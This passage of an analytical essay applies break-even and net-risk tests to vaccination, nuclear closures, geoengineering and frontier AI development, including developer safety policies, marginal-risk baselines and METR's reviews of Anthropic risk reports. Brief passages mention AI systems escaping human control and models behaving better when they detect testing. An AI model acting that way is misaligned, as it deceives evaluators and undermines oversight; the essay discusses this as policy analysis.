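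That compares vaccination with doing nothing. One adviser, Russell Alexander, raised the option of making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. Compared with a stockpile, early vaccination saves only the people who would die before the stored vaccine could protect them.

| Share of the 5,000 lives lost by waiting | Lives saved by vaccinating early, if a pandemic comes | Break-even probability of a pandemic |
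|---|---|---|
| 100% (no stockpile) | 5,000 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 1.2% |
| 25% | 1,250 | 2.4% |
| 10% | 500 | 6% |

If the response is fast enough, the break-even point rises into the range where the advisers disagreed. Sencer's staff had dismissed the stockpile because immunity takes two weeks to develop and air travel could spread the virus faster than that. Sceptical state officials later claimed they could have planned and carried out vaccination within two months of a new outbreak. Nobody had tested either claim, and the choice depended more on these claims than on the exact chance of a pandemic.

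Neustadt and Fineberg criticise Sencer for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to inject people, because the two had different deadlines. Manufacturers needed an answer within about two weeks, because they grew the vaccine in eggs and would soon lose their egg supply. The decision about injections could wait until the vaccine was ready. Alexander had also asked what evidence would make the government stop and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody at the meeting answered him.

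One reason may be that the case for vaccination left out harm from the vaccine. Another adviser, Reuel Stallones, described the logic as a grid of four boxes, covering a pandemic or no pandemic, with or without a vaccination programme. He marked avoidable harm to public health in only one box, a pandemic without a programme. The patients paralysed in 1976 belonged in the box for a programme without a pandemic, which he had marked as harmless.

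In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) defend the decision, though they say its timing deserves serious debate. They argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, and that $137 million was little to spend against a pandemic. This is a strong argument for making the vaccine, since an unused dose costs only money. It is a weaker argument for injecting 45 million people, because overreacting then kills people too.

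The government eventually based its use of the vaccine on evidence of disease. In February 1977, after a different influenza strain broke out in a Miami nursing home, the new health secretary released a combined vaccine against both strains for people at high risk. The vaccine was as dangerous as it had been in December, but these people were now more likely to need it.

### Smallpox and the chance of an attack

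Smallpox had disappeared from nature by 1980, but after the 2001 terrorist attacks American officials feared that someone might release stored virus. The vaccine contains a live virus and occasionally kills. In December 2002 President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate 500,000 health workers first, then up to 10 million emergency workers, and finally any members of the public who insisted.

The harm from vaccination was fairly well known, but the chance of an attack was not. Break-even analysis suits this situation because you can calculate the threshold before estimating the unknown probability. If a precaution is certain to cause C deaths and would prevent B deaths in a disaster, it saves lives on balance when the probability of the disaster is greater than C/B.

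Samuel Bozzette and colleagues estimated both quantities in *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy*. They modelled five releases of the virus, using data from European and North American outbreaks since the Second World War. For each, they first assumed that nobody had been vaccinated in advance and that officials isolated patients and vaccinated their contacts.

| Release | Expected deaths |
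|---|---|
| Laboratory accident or leak | 7 |
| Infected people spreading the virus | 19 |
| Attack on a building | 300 |
| Airport attack, low impact | 2,735 |
| Airport attack, high impact | 54,729 |

Vaccinating health workers in advance would kill 25 people nationwide. If the only threat were a laboratory release, vaccination could never save lives on net, because it would kill more people than the release would. It would save lives on net if the probability of a building attack was above 22 percent, or if the probability of the high-impact airport attack was above 0.2 percent.

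Dividing 25 by each threshold gives the number of lives advance vaccination would save if the attack happened, about 114 in the building and 12,500 at the airport. A government facing both threats can add the expected lives saved from each. If the building attack had a 10 percent chance and the airport attack a 0.1 percent chance, vaccination would save about 24 lives in expectation (11.4 + 12.5), just short of the 25 lost to vaccination itself.

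Vaccinating the public as well would raise the number of vaccine deaths from 25 to 482. Bozzette and colleagues say only that the probability of an attack would have to be much higher to justify this, but a minimum can be worked out from their figures. Even in the worst airport attack, the extra 457 deaths could save at most the 42,000 or so people who would still die if only health workers were vaccinated, so the probability of that attack would have to be at least 1 percent. Between 0.2 and 1 percent, vaccinating only health workers would minimise expected deaths, so officials could settle on that policy without agreeing on a precise probability.

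They still had to decide whether the chance was above or below 0.2 percent, with no record of smallpox attacks to guide them. John Modlin, who chaired the government's vaccine advisers, said they had been told the risk was low but not zero, and that they could not put a number on it, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program*. In June 2002 they recommended vaccinating no more than 20,000 people. In October they raised this to 500,000, after the press had reported that the administration was considering that number.

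The calculation is different for the person being vaccinated. Martin Meltzer of the CDC compared the risks in *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), taking the risk of a serious reaction as 1 in 100,000. If there is a 1 in 10 chance of an attack that infects 1,000 people in a country of 280 million before anyone detects it, a person's chance of being one of them is 1 in 2.8 million, far smaller than the risk from the vaccine. For a health worker with a 1 in 100 chance of meeting an infectious patient after an attack, the two risks are equal when the chance of an attack is about 1 in 1,000.

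The vaccine's risks were less well known than they had seemed. During the programme, doctors found that it caused inflammation in or around the heart in about 1 in 10,000 people, a complication that Meltzer's main calculation had not included. Most patients recovered, but for anyone who counted it as a serious reaction, the chance of an attack would have to be ten times higher to justify vaccination, or 1 in 100 for the same health worker.

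By the end of 2004, fewer than 40,000 people had been vaccinated. According to Relias Media's *IOM*, reports of heart problems helped to slow the programme, which had nearly ended within six months. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) puts more weight on the government's failure to explain why it wanted the vaccinations. Health workers were willing to prepare for an attack, but many declined to take a known risk when officials would tell them so little about the threat.

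One university health system answered Alexander's 1976 question for itself. It made plans but would vaccinate its staff only if a case of smallpox appeared anywhere in the world, the government told it of a serious risk, or someone found the virus outside the two approved laboratories. This policy spares staff the vaccine if no attack comes, but the first sign of an attack might be a patient in the system's own emergency room.

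### Closing nuclear plants

The vaccination programmes accepted a small, fairly certain harm to guard against a disaster. Closing a nuclear plant can involve the same tradeoff, because the power source that replaces it may steadily kill people without attracting attention.

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and set dates for closing the rest. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha studied the effects of the closures between 2011 and 2017. They trained a statistical model on hourly power plant records to predict how much each plant would have generated if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports made up most of the lost nuclear output, and the economists estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

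Their model covers the electricity market and air pollution but not the chance of a nuclear accident, for which they relied on other people's estimates. They concluded that a policymaker would have to overestimate the danger of an accident considerably to think the closures worthwhile.

By 2017 the world's reactors had run for about 17,000 reactor-years and had two accidents with very large radioactive releases, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the eight closed German reactors would have one such accident in about 1,060 years. If the closures caused 1,100 deaths a year, the accident would have to kill more than a million people (1,100 × 1,060) for the closures to prevent as many deaths as they caused. Estimates of the eventual deaths from Chernobyl range from about 4,000 to 60,000. Even if German reactors were ten times as likely as the average reactor to have such an accident, it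 would still have to kill about 117,000 people.

Two accidents are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and Germany is more densely populated than the area around Chernobyl. The calculation also ignores the people who would lose their homes. Still, these errors and omissions would have to be very large to change the conclusion about deaths. They matter more in a full cost-benefit analysis, because an accident could make land worth many billions unusable.

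Japan shut down every reactor for a time, and utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead, which raised electricity prices by as much as 38 percent in some regions. Prices rose more in regions that had depended more on nuclear power, so Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi could compare places with large and small increases. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. The researchers estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28 percent of Japan's population.

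They compared this figure with the 1,232 deaths that an earlier study had attributed to the evacuation around Fukushima, and concluded that stopping the reactors had killed more people than the accident. A net-risk test requires a different comparison, because closing reactors after March 2011 could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. The benefit of closing them was the chance of preventing another accident, which their study did not estimate.

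The conclusion about Japan is less certain than the one about Germany. If higher prices caused deaths at the same rate nationwide as in the 21 cities, they killed about 1,140 people a year. At the worldwide accident rate, Japan's 50 remaining reactors would have a very large release about once in 170 years, so the break-even death toll would be about 194,000. But Japan's own reactors had run for only about 1,500 reactor-years when Fukushima failed. At one accident per 1,500 reactor-years, the 50 reactors would have an accident about every 30 years, and the break-even toll would fall to about 34,000, which is within the range of estimates of deaths from Chernobyl.

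Neither rate is obviously right. Japan has more earthquakes and tsunamis than most countries, but a rate based on one accident could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The study also left out deaths from the extra air pollution, which would raise the break-even toll. A short shutdown to check other plants for the same weakness is easier to justify than a long one, because inspectors learn most of what they can early on, while the deaths continue every winter.

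### Solar geoengineering

With solar geoengineering, catastrophe is possible on both sides. The most discussed version would use aircraft to spread reflective particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Particles from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had this effect, lowering the average global temperature by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so.

The target risk is the damage from warming, including a small chance of extreme damage. The countervailing risks include shifts in rainfall, harm to the ozone layer and conflict over who controls the temperature. Another is *termination shock*. If a war or economic collapse stopped the flights, much of the warming the particles had masked would return within a decade or two, too fast for many farms and ecosystems to adapt.

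In 2022 Tyler Felgenhauer, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues proposed a risk-risk analysis of geoengineering with particles. They argued that the baseline for judging the particles should be a warming world without them, not a world without danger. A person who considers only the side effects of geoengineering is applying an added-risk test.

A later critique, *Reconstructing Risk–Risk Analysis to Support Effective Governance of High-Risk Climate Interventions*, objects to how the leading proposal for such an analysis frames the choice. It argues that the method plays down how different responses to climate change affect one another and ignores other exceptional measures. It also argues that most appeals to risk-risk analysis in this debate serve mainly as rhetoric for continuing the research.

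Invented figures, in units of expected harm, show how much the framing can matter.

| Option | Harm from warming | Harm from the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow emission cuts, no particles | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Slow emission cuts, with particles | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Even slower cuts, because particles are available | 65 | 40 | 105 |
| Fast emission cuts, no particles | 60 | 10 | 70 |

An analyst who compares only the first two rows will recommend the particles. The third row covers the possibility that governments will cut emissions less because they expect the particles to cool the planet. They would then need more particles for longer, and the total would be worse than if they had never used them. The fourth row adds an alternative that is better than all the others.

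A supporter could reply by adding a fifth row, with fast cuts and a small quantity of particles, for a total of perhaps 55. So the method doesn't favour geoengineering if the analyst includes every serious option. The harder dispute is about which rows are realistic. A supporter may say that governments have had decades to make fast cuts and won't make them now, so the realistic baseline is slow cuts. But that forecast is partly about the people making the choice, and a government that treats its own slowness as fixed can use it to justify almost any remedy.

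According to the critique, better methods would help, but such technologies should be governed in a more precautionary way. Precaution offers less clear guidance here, since both using the particles and refusing them could end badly.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle has many versions. Under the mild one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A net-risk test is compatible with this version, because it also counts harms that are only probable. Stronger versions forbid an activity that might do serious harm until its supporters show that it is safe.

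In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein criticized strong versions of the precautionary principle mainly because they forbid every option, including doing nothing, which carries its own risks. They forbid running a nuclear reactor because it might melt down, and they forbid closing it because that might lead to more coal smoke. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. They fear a new technology more than a familiar one, and a loss more than a missed gain of the same size.

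*Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks* (Viscusi, Huber and Bell, 2019) provides some evidence of how people respond to uncertain risks. The researchers asked Americans what they would pay to remove traces of prescription drugs from drinking water, after telling them that scientists did not know whether the traces were harmful. The average answer was $157 a year per household. The researchers calculated that this would make sense if the traces were killing about 5,100 Americans a year, roughly as many as die from injuries at work. The World Health Organization had found that the doses were typically less than a thousandth of the smallest effective dose and recommended no action.

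In a second survey, about BPA in water bottles, people who thought the chemical affected them would pay $205 a year, and people who weren't sure would pay $174. A government that followed these preferences would spend heavily on whatever danger people understood least. But the surveys concern small risks to individuals, so we can learn little from them about how to treat a possible catastrophe.

Sunstein still accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes. When regulators face a possible catastrophe and can't assign probabilities, he thinks it can be reasonable to follow *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He adds that they must consider what the precaution costs and whether it would itself cause a catastrophe.

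Maximin needs limits. John Harsanyi objected that anyone who followed it consistently would never cross a road, since the worst outcome of crossing is death. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered by limiting maximin to cases that meet three conditions he took from Rawls. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and face an unacceptable outcome under the alternatives. Crossing a road doesn't meet the first condition. Gardiner also requires the feared outcome to be realistic, because otherwise anyone could block a project by imagining a disaster.

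The philosopher Daniel Steel replies to Sunstein's charge of paralysis in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that a usable version of the principle must specify how serious the harm is, how good the evidence for it must be, and what remedy follows. It must also be consistent, meaning that it doesn't forbid the remedy it recommends. If the evidence that a reactor might melt down is good enough to justify closing it, the evidence that coal smoke is harmful is good enough to count against replacing it with coal power. If closure failed this test, a regulator would have to look for another remedy, such as replacing the reactor with wind power or making it safer.

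This answers Sunstein's objection wherever a remedy exists that doesn't bring a comparable danger. It also makes precaution look much more like a net-risk test, since the regulator has to examine the countervailing risks before acting. The two sides still disagree about how to treat probabilities that nobody can estimate well. Defenders of expected values will use a rough figure, because any decision implies one. Defenders of precaution will reply that a made-up figure can hide the danger, as in the bottom row of the factory example, where a tenfold error reverses the verdict.

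When either option might lead to catastrophe, applying the same standard to both doesn't give a simple answer. Wiener thinks the case for acting in advance is strongest for extreme global risks, but he insists that the precautions may involve "catastrophe–catastrophe trade-offs" that analysts still have to assess. A government considering geoengineering, for example, has to compare the risks of using it with the risks of not using it, even if one option is called cautious.

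### When the first error is final

Aaron Wildavsky, who popularised the slogan "richer is safer", also gave one of the best-known arguments against precaution. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he defended trial and error against what he called "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try anything until they can guarantee it will do no harm. He argued that people rarely know in advance which new things are dangerous, and that they learn by trying them on a small scale and correcting the mistakes. A society that forbids the trials loses that knowledge and any new technology that would have made it safer.

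The airbag's history supports him. Engineers learned from the deaths of children how to build a bag that protected nearly everyone, and no earlier analysis had predicted how well the redesign would work. But this required investigators who could see each error and manufacturers who could correct it.

In the earlier drug example, early approval was worthwhile only if the regulator could withdraw a bad drug within about eight and a half months of the trial's result. If the regulator could never withdraw it, the losses would keep growing and eventually exceed any one-time gain.

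Wiener identifies a related problem for what he calls adaptive regulation, in which agencies make a rule, monitor its effects and revise it. This can work for disasters that strike one region, because the rest of the world can learn from them, but no regulator would be left to apply the lesson of a disaster that ended civilisation.

A record without disaster is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose each trial of a technology has a 1 percent chance of causing an irreversible disaster. After 50 trials, there is still a 61 percent chance that nothing has gone wrong, and people may conclude that the technology is safe. After 69 trials, the chance that disaster has struck reaches one half. As a rule of thumb, n years without a disaster rule out only yearly chances above about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence, so 80 clean years are compatible with a yearly chance of almost 4 percent.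 If the disaster would have killed everyone, even that inference is doubtful, because people could only ever observe a clean record.

Wildavsky's method can still help with the parts of a dangerous system. Engineers can test a reactor's pumps until they break and study near misses such as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which damaged a reactor core but released little radiation. Their estimates of the risk of a large accident then rest partly on small failures they have observed. But the estimates are only as good as the model that combines the parts. At Fukushima, a single tsunami disabled backup generators that were supposed to cover for one another.

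A small trial helps only if it behaves like the full-scale version. Alan Robock and colleagues argued in 2010 that small trials of solar geoengineering don't meet this condition. A small release of particles could show how they spread, but its effect on rainfall and temperature would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the weather. To measure those effects, researchers would have to release so many particles for so long that the experiment would amount to deployment.

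## Applying the tests to AI and catastrophe

Solar geoengineering is still a proposal, but companies are already building AI systems that they say could one day cause a catastrophe. Several defend their choices with claims about total risk. Some argue that a careful developer makes the world safer by remaining among the leading developers. Some say that a developer adds almost no danger by matching what a rival has already released. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a separate argument that counts the ordinary deaths advanced AI might prevent.

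### Staying in the race

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to apply an added-risk test to itself. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that the company's earlier safety policies committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It defends the change in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could end up less safe. The least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

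Anthropic's argument has the same form as the rule that lets EPA keep a slightly carcinogenic fungicide in use because it prevents a more dangerous mould. But the fungicide kills mould by a known mechanism, while the benefit in Anthropic's case depends on how rival companies behave.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains how the benefit is supposed to arise. He describes a "race to the top" in which Anthropic raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build the technology responsibly, and he says this works far better from the frontier. As evidence, he lists choices that cost the company money, including support for a California AI safety law and strong safeguards against biological misuse.

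A law binds Anthropic's rivals as well as Anthropic, so it can also lower the risk that rivals create. Safeguards on Claude lower only the risk that Anthropic adds, unless rivals copy them. A company doesn't have to be at the frontier to support laws, since organisations that build no models also lobby for them.

Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, who had objected that Anthropic abandoned its promise to slow down or stop on its own. Calvin also cited the company's heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business and that the policy needed flexibility. But if every developer believed the remark about second place, none of them could slow down, and each one's speed would give the others a reason to hurry. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that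 the new policy broke promises that many people had relied on. That weakens the race to the top, because rivals are less likely to follow a leader whose commitments may not last.

Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model, roughly one that can automate AI research, in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and good evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, every competitor at that level can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic can't yet do the same. Neither commitment covers a close race that includes one careless company. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to.

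### Matching a rival's weaker safeguards

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the safety policies that thirteen AI developers had published by October 2025. At least six referred in some way to the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy was the most detailed. It allowed OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic had a similar clause, which it replaced in its 2026 policy.

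The case for such clauses is that a safeguard is wasted if anyone can bypass it. If a terrorist can already get help from one model, refusing the same help on another changes little. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A new model adds little risk if it only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and widely available. But the framework notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with the alternatives.

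For misuse, the reasoning holds only if bad actors know about the riskier model and can easily switch to it. Suppose 100 people want to do harm and 30 of them know only the developer's model. Its safeguards stop 95 percent of them, so 1.5 of the 30 succeed on average. If the developer weakens its safeguards to match a rival's, which stop 60 percent, 12 of the 30 succeed. Williams and colleagues add that bad actors may combine two models with different strengths to do something neither model could do alone.

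The reasoning is weaker for accidents, because a second careless product reaches more people. It is weakest for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. If one risky model has a 1 percent chance of causing this, adding a second like it nearly doubles the chance, since the first model is still there.

A developer also has to judge a rival's model without seeing all of its safeguards. Even a developer's own models are hard to judge. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them.

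### When each developer's share looks small

The blog post *marginal risk is bs* objects to the concept of *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds relative to a chosen baseline. Its analogy is a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic. The existence of other dangerous laboratories would be a bad excuse for running it. One reader replied that AI companies claim to improve the odds of a good outcome, not merely to add little harm. The author answered that the objection was to the concept itself and the unacceptable risks it is used to justify.

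A frontier developer does not necessarily account for an equal share of the total risk, which would be a third to a tenth with three to ten developers. In an example from the discussion below *marginal risk is bs*, three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building a system that could kill everyone. The first to build one determines the outcome, and each has only a 10 percent chance of having made its system safe enough.

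The chance that at least one of the three developers succeeds is 99.2 percent (1 − 0.2³), so the chance of disaster is 0.9 × 99.2 percent, or about 89 percent. If one developer drops out, the chance that at least one of the others succeeds is still 96 percent, and the chance of disaster is 86 percent. Each developer can truthfully say that its participation adds less than 3 percentage points to the risk, although the three together create a risk of about 89 percent.

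Williams and colleagues compare this to someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts hold every owner liable. Meta's 2025 policy had the same gap as the owners' defence. It classed a model as critical only if a disaster would not occur without that model, so if two models were each sufficient to cause the disaster, neither would qualify.

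Developers can also each justify going ahead by predicting that the other will. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warned that if companies take into account the systems they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will. Suppose two developers would each add 3 points of catastrophe risk alone, or 5 points together, and each has a limit of 2.5. A developer that assumes its rival will wait must also wait, because it would add 3 points. If it assumes its rival will go ahead, it counts only 5 − 3 = 2 points as its own and can go ahead too. If both assume this, both pass their own tests and together add 5 points of risk, instead of the zero they would add if both waited.

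### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two baselines for measuring the risk a model adds. A *pre-AI baseline* is a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI baseline* includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists other baselines in use, including human performance and a company's own previous model.

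Suppose each new model adds 0.5 percentage points of catastrophe risk to what the last one left behind.

| Model | Added since the previous model | Added since before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2nd | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3rd | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5th | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 10th | 0.5 | 5.0 |

A developer that allows itself 1 point per model will approve all ten on a post-AI baseline but would stop at the third on a pre-AI baseline. If two companies take turns releasing models and each uses the other's latest as its baseline, neither ever has to compare a model with the world before the first release.

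Williams and colleagues point out that other industries also use relative standards. Under a French transport principle, a new system must be at least as safe as the existing one, so safety can only stay the same or improve. But if an AI developer may lower its safeguards to just above a careless rival's, its standard can fall whenever the rival's does.

Still, a baseline should describe the world without the action, so a post-AI baseline is the right one for deciding whether a single release will make a difference. It can't show whether the total risk is acceptable, so a developer should report both the release's effect and the total. Both should be in percentage points, because a relative increase doesn't show how many people are affected. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from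 shark attacks.

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Anthropic already uses a pre-AI baseline in one case. To decide whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, it compares the model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

### Bostrom's comparison with ordinary deaths

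Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers whether people now alive would live longer if someone built *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than humans. He assumes that it would either kill everyone at once, with probability x, or provide medicine that stops ageing. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true when x is below about 97 percent. The 40 is the average number of years people have left, roughly a world life expectancy of 73 minus a typical age of just over 30. The 1,400 is how long people would live on average if their yearly chance of dying stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent. The threshold depends heavily on this figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, launching would be worthwhile only for x below 33 percent.

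This is a test of net risk, but not of net catastrophe risk. Suppose superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, but would remove a 5 percent chance that something else does. It would fail a test of net catastrophe risk, because it raises that risk by 15 percentage points. It would pass Bostrom's test by a wide margin, because 0.8 × 1,400 is 1,120 years. Almost all the deaths his formula weighs against the catastrophe come from ageing and disease, so a developer can't use the 97 percent figure as evidence that its project makes catastrophe less likely.

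Bostrom limits his argument to the interests of people who already exist, leaving future generations to later work. He also excludes more exotic considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. Because the formula compares only launching now with never launching, he models delay as well. He finds that the best policy is often to move quickly towards the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment, but he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

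A rough version of the timing problem shows that the two tests can lead to opposite conclusions about delay. Suppose five years of safety research would cut the risk of extinction from 20 to 10 percent. With 40 years of life left on average, about 12 percent of people would die during the wait. Expected remaining life would then be 0.88 × 0.9 × 1,400, plus about five years lived while waiting, or roughly 1,117 years. Launching at once gives 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120 years. The wait is therefore slightly worse for the average person now alive, but it is clearly worthwhile on a test of net catastrophe risk because it halves the risk of extinction.

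That average doesn't show the conflict between generations. An 80-year-old might have a one in three chance of dying during the five years, so waiting would lower their chance of living to see a successful launch from 80 percent to about 60 percent. For a healthy 20-year-old, waiting would raise that chance from 80 percent to about 90 percent.

The argument also changes greatly if future people count. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays could be best on that view. Suppose 8 billion people are alive now, and future people would each live 75 years but will be born only if humanity survives.

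| Future people if humanity survives | Highest acceptable risk (x) |
|---|---|
| None counted | 97% |
| 100 billion | 58% |
| 1 trillion | 13% |
| 10 trillion | 1.4% |

Some opponents would reject the launch even on Bostrom's terms. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that building superintelligence would kill everyone, think disaster is almost certain. If x is 99 percent, launching leaves people an average of 14 more years of life instead of 40.

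Others compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to dangerous surgery for a heart patient, because refusing also leads to death. His analogy accounts for the danger of doing nothing, but the patient consents to the surgery, while whoever launches superintelligence chooses for 8 billion people, including 20-year-olds who would rather wait.

### One decision in numbers

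A developer that claims to reduce catastrophe risk needs a different calculation. Suppose its work adds 2 percentage points of risk. A less careful rival would create 4 points if the developer stayed out, and the developer's presence displaces a share d of that. The net change is

2 − 4d

so the developer breaks even if it displaces half of its rival's risk. If its entry also makes everyone hurry, and the haste adds 1 point, it has to displace three quarters.

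| Share of the rival's risk displaced (d) | Net change in points | Net change if the race also speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2 | +3 |
| 25% | +1 | +2 |
| 50% | 0 | +1 |
| 75% | −1 | 0 |
| 100% | −2 | −1 |

A company can take a rival's customers without displacing the risk the rival creates. A rival that loses half its sales may still train the same model, and the danger from a system that escapes during testing doesn't depend on how many subscribers the rival has. Lost sales reduce the risk only if they lead the rival to build less dangerous systems or build them more slowly, and they could also make the rival more reckless.

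Amodei's race to the top would add another term. If the developer's example or lobbying led rivals to adopt safeguards that removed 1 point of risk, that reduction would cancel the point added by haste, and the break-even share would return to one half.

ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) provides some evidence about haste. It reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, even though Amodei had called for a slowdown. To fill in the last column of the table, an analyst would also have to know how much faster Anthropic's rivals moved as a result.

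### How good the estimates are

The calculation used exact numbers, but developers mostly describe catastrophic risk in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company calls severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "very unlikely" and says its protections are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

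Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 percent and "somewhat likely" to mean 75 percent. The remaining risk is then 1 percent × 0.25, or 0.25 percent. If another reader takes them to mean 5 percent and 55 percent, the remaining risk is 5 percent × 0.45, or 2.25 percent. In the worked decision, leaving out the effect of haste, the first reader would require the developer to displace 6 percent of its rival's risk, and the second 56 percent.

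METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk from its July models low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

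Limited capability will become a weaker reason as the models improve. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

METR reached a similar verdict about AI systems that automate AI research. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February claim that the risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI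 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

So reviewers with unusual access have tended to accept Anthropic's conclusion without accepting its argument for it. The risk from a company's own models is also the easiest number to estimate. Estimating the rival's 4 points would require similar access to the rival, and estimating d would also require knowing what the rival would have done in circumstances that never occurred.

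### Substitution shares and behavioural responses

The displaced share d is closely related to the substitution share in a chemical ban. Sri Lanka could check its forecast about pesticides because hospitals recorded which product each patient had swallowed. AI developers could collect similar data on misuse. If they pooled their records of blocked requests, they might learn how often a person refused by one model gets help from another. But companies have commercial and privacy reasons not to share these records, and the most dangerous users will hide their identities. A catastrophe that has never happened offers no cases to trace, so analysts can describe the substitution effect but can't measure it.

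Behavioural responses are at least as important for AI as for seat belts, and harder to study. Economists could compare states with and without belt laws, but there are only a few frontier developers, all competing with each other, so no comparable group is unaffected when one changes its policy. Unlike drivers in different states, AI companies also plan around each other's policies, and a published promise to relax safeguards if a rival does may affect what the rival decides.

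The models can respond too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Unlike a pesticide, a model could behave better because it is being tested. If it does, good test results are weaker evidence of safety, and Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its own assessment.

### The same standard for harms and benefits

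Under the mirror-image principle, an analyst applies the same standard to helpful and harmful side effects. The principle transfers well to AI because it requires consistency rather than data. A developer that counts its good influence on rivals should also count the haste it causes, and hold both to the same standard of proof.

When industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks from other developers, its rules require it to publish a comparison with competitors, the role that comparison played in its decision, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to promote regulation. None of these four items explicitly covers how much Anthropic's own releases speed up its rivals. A general requirement to discuss other material considerations might cover this effect, but a separate item would make it harder to leave out.

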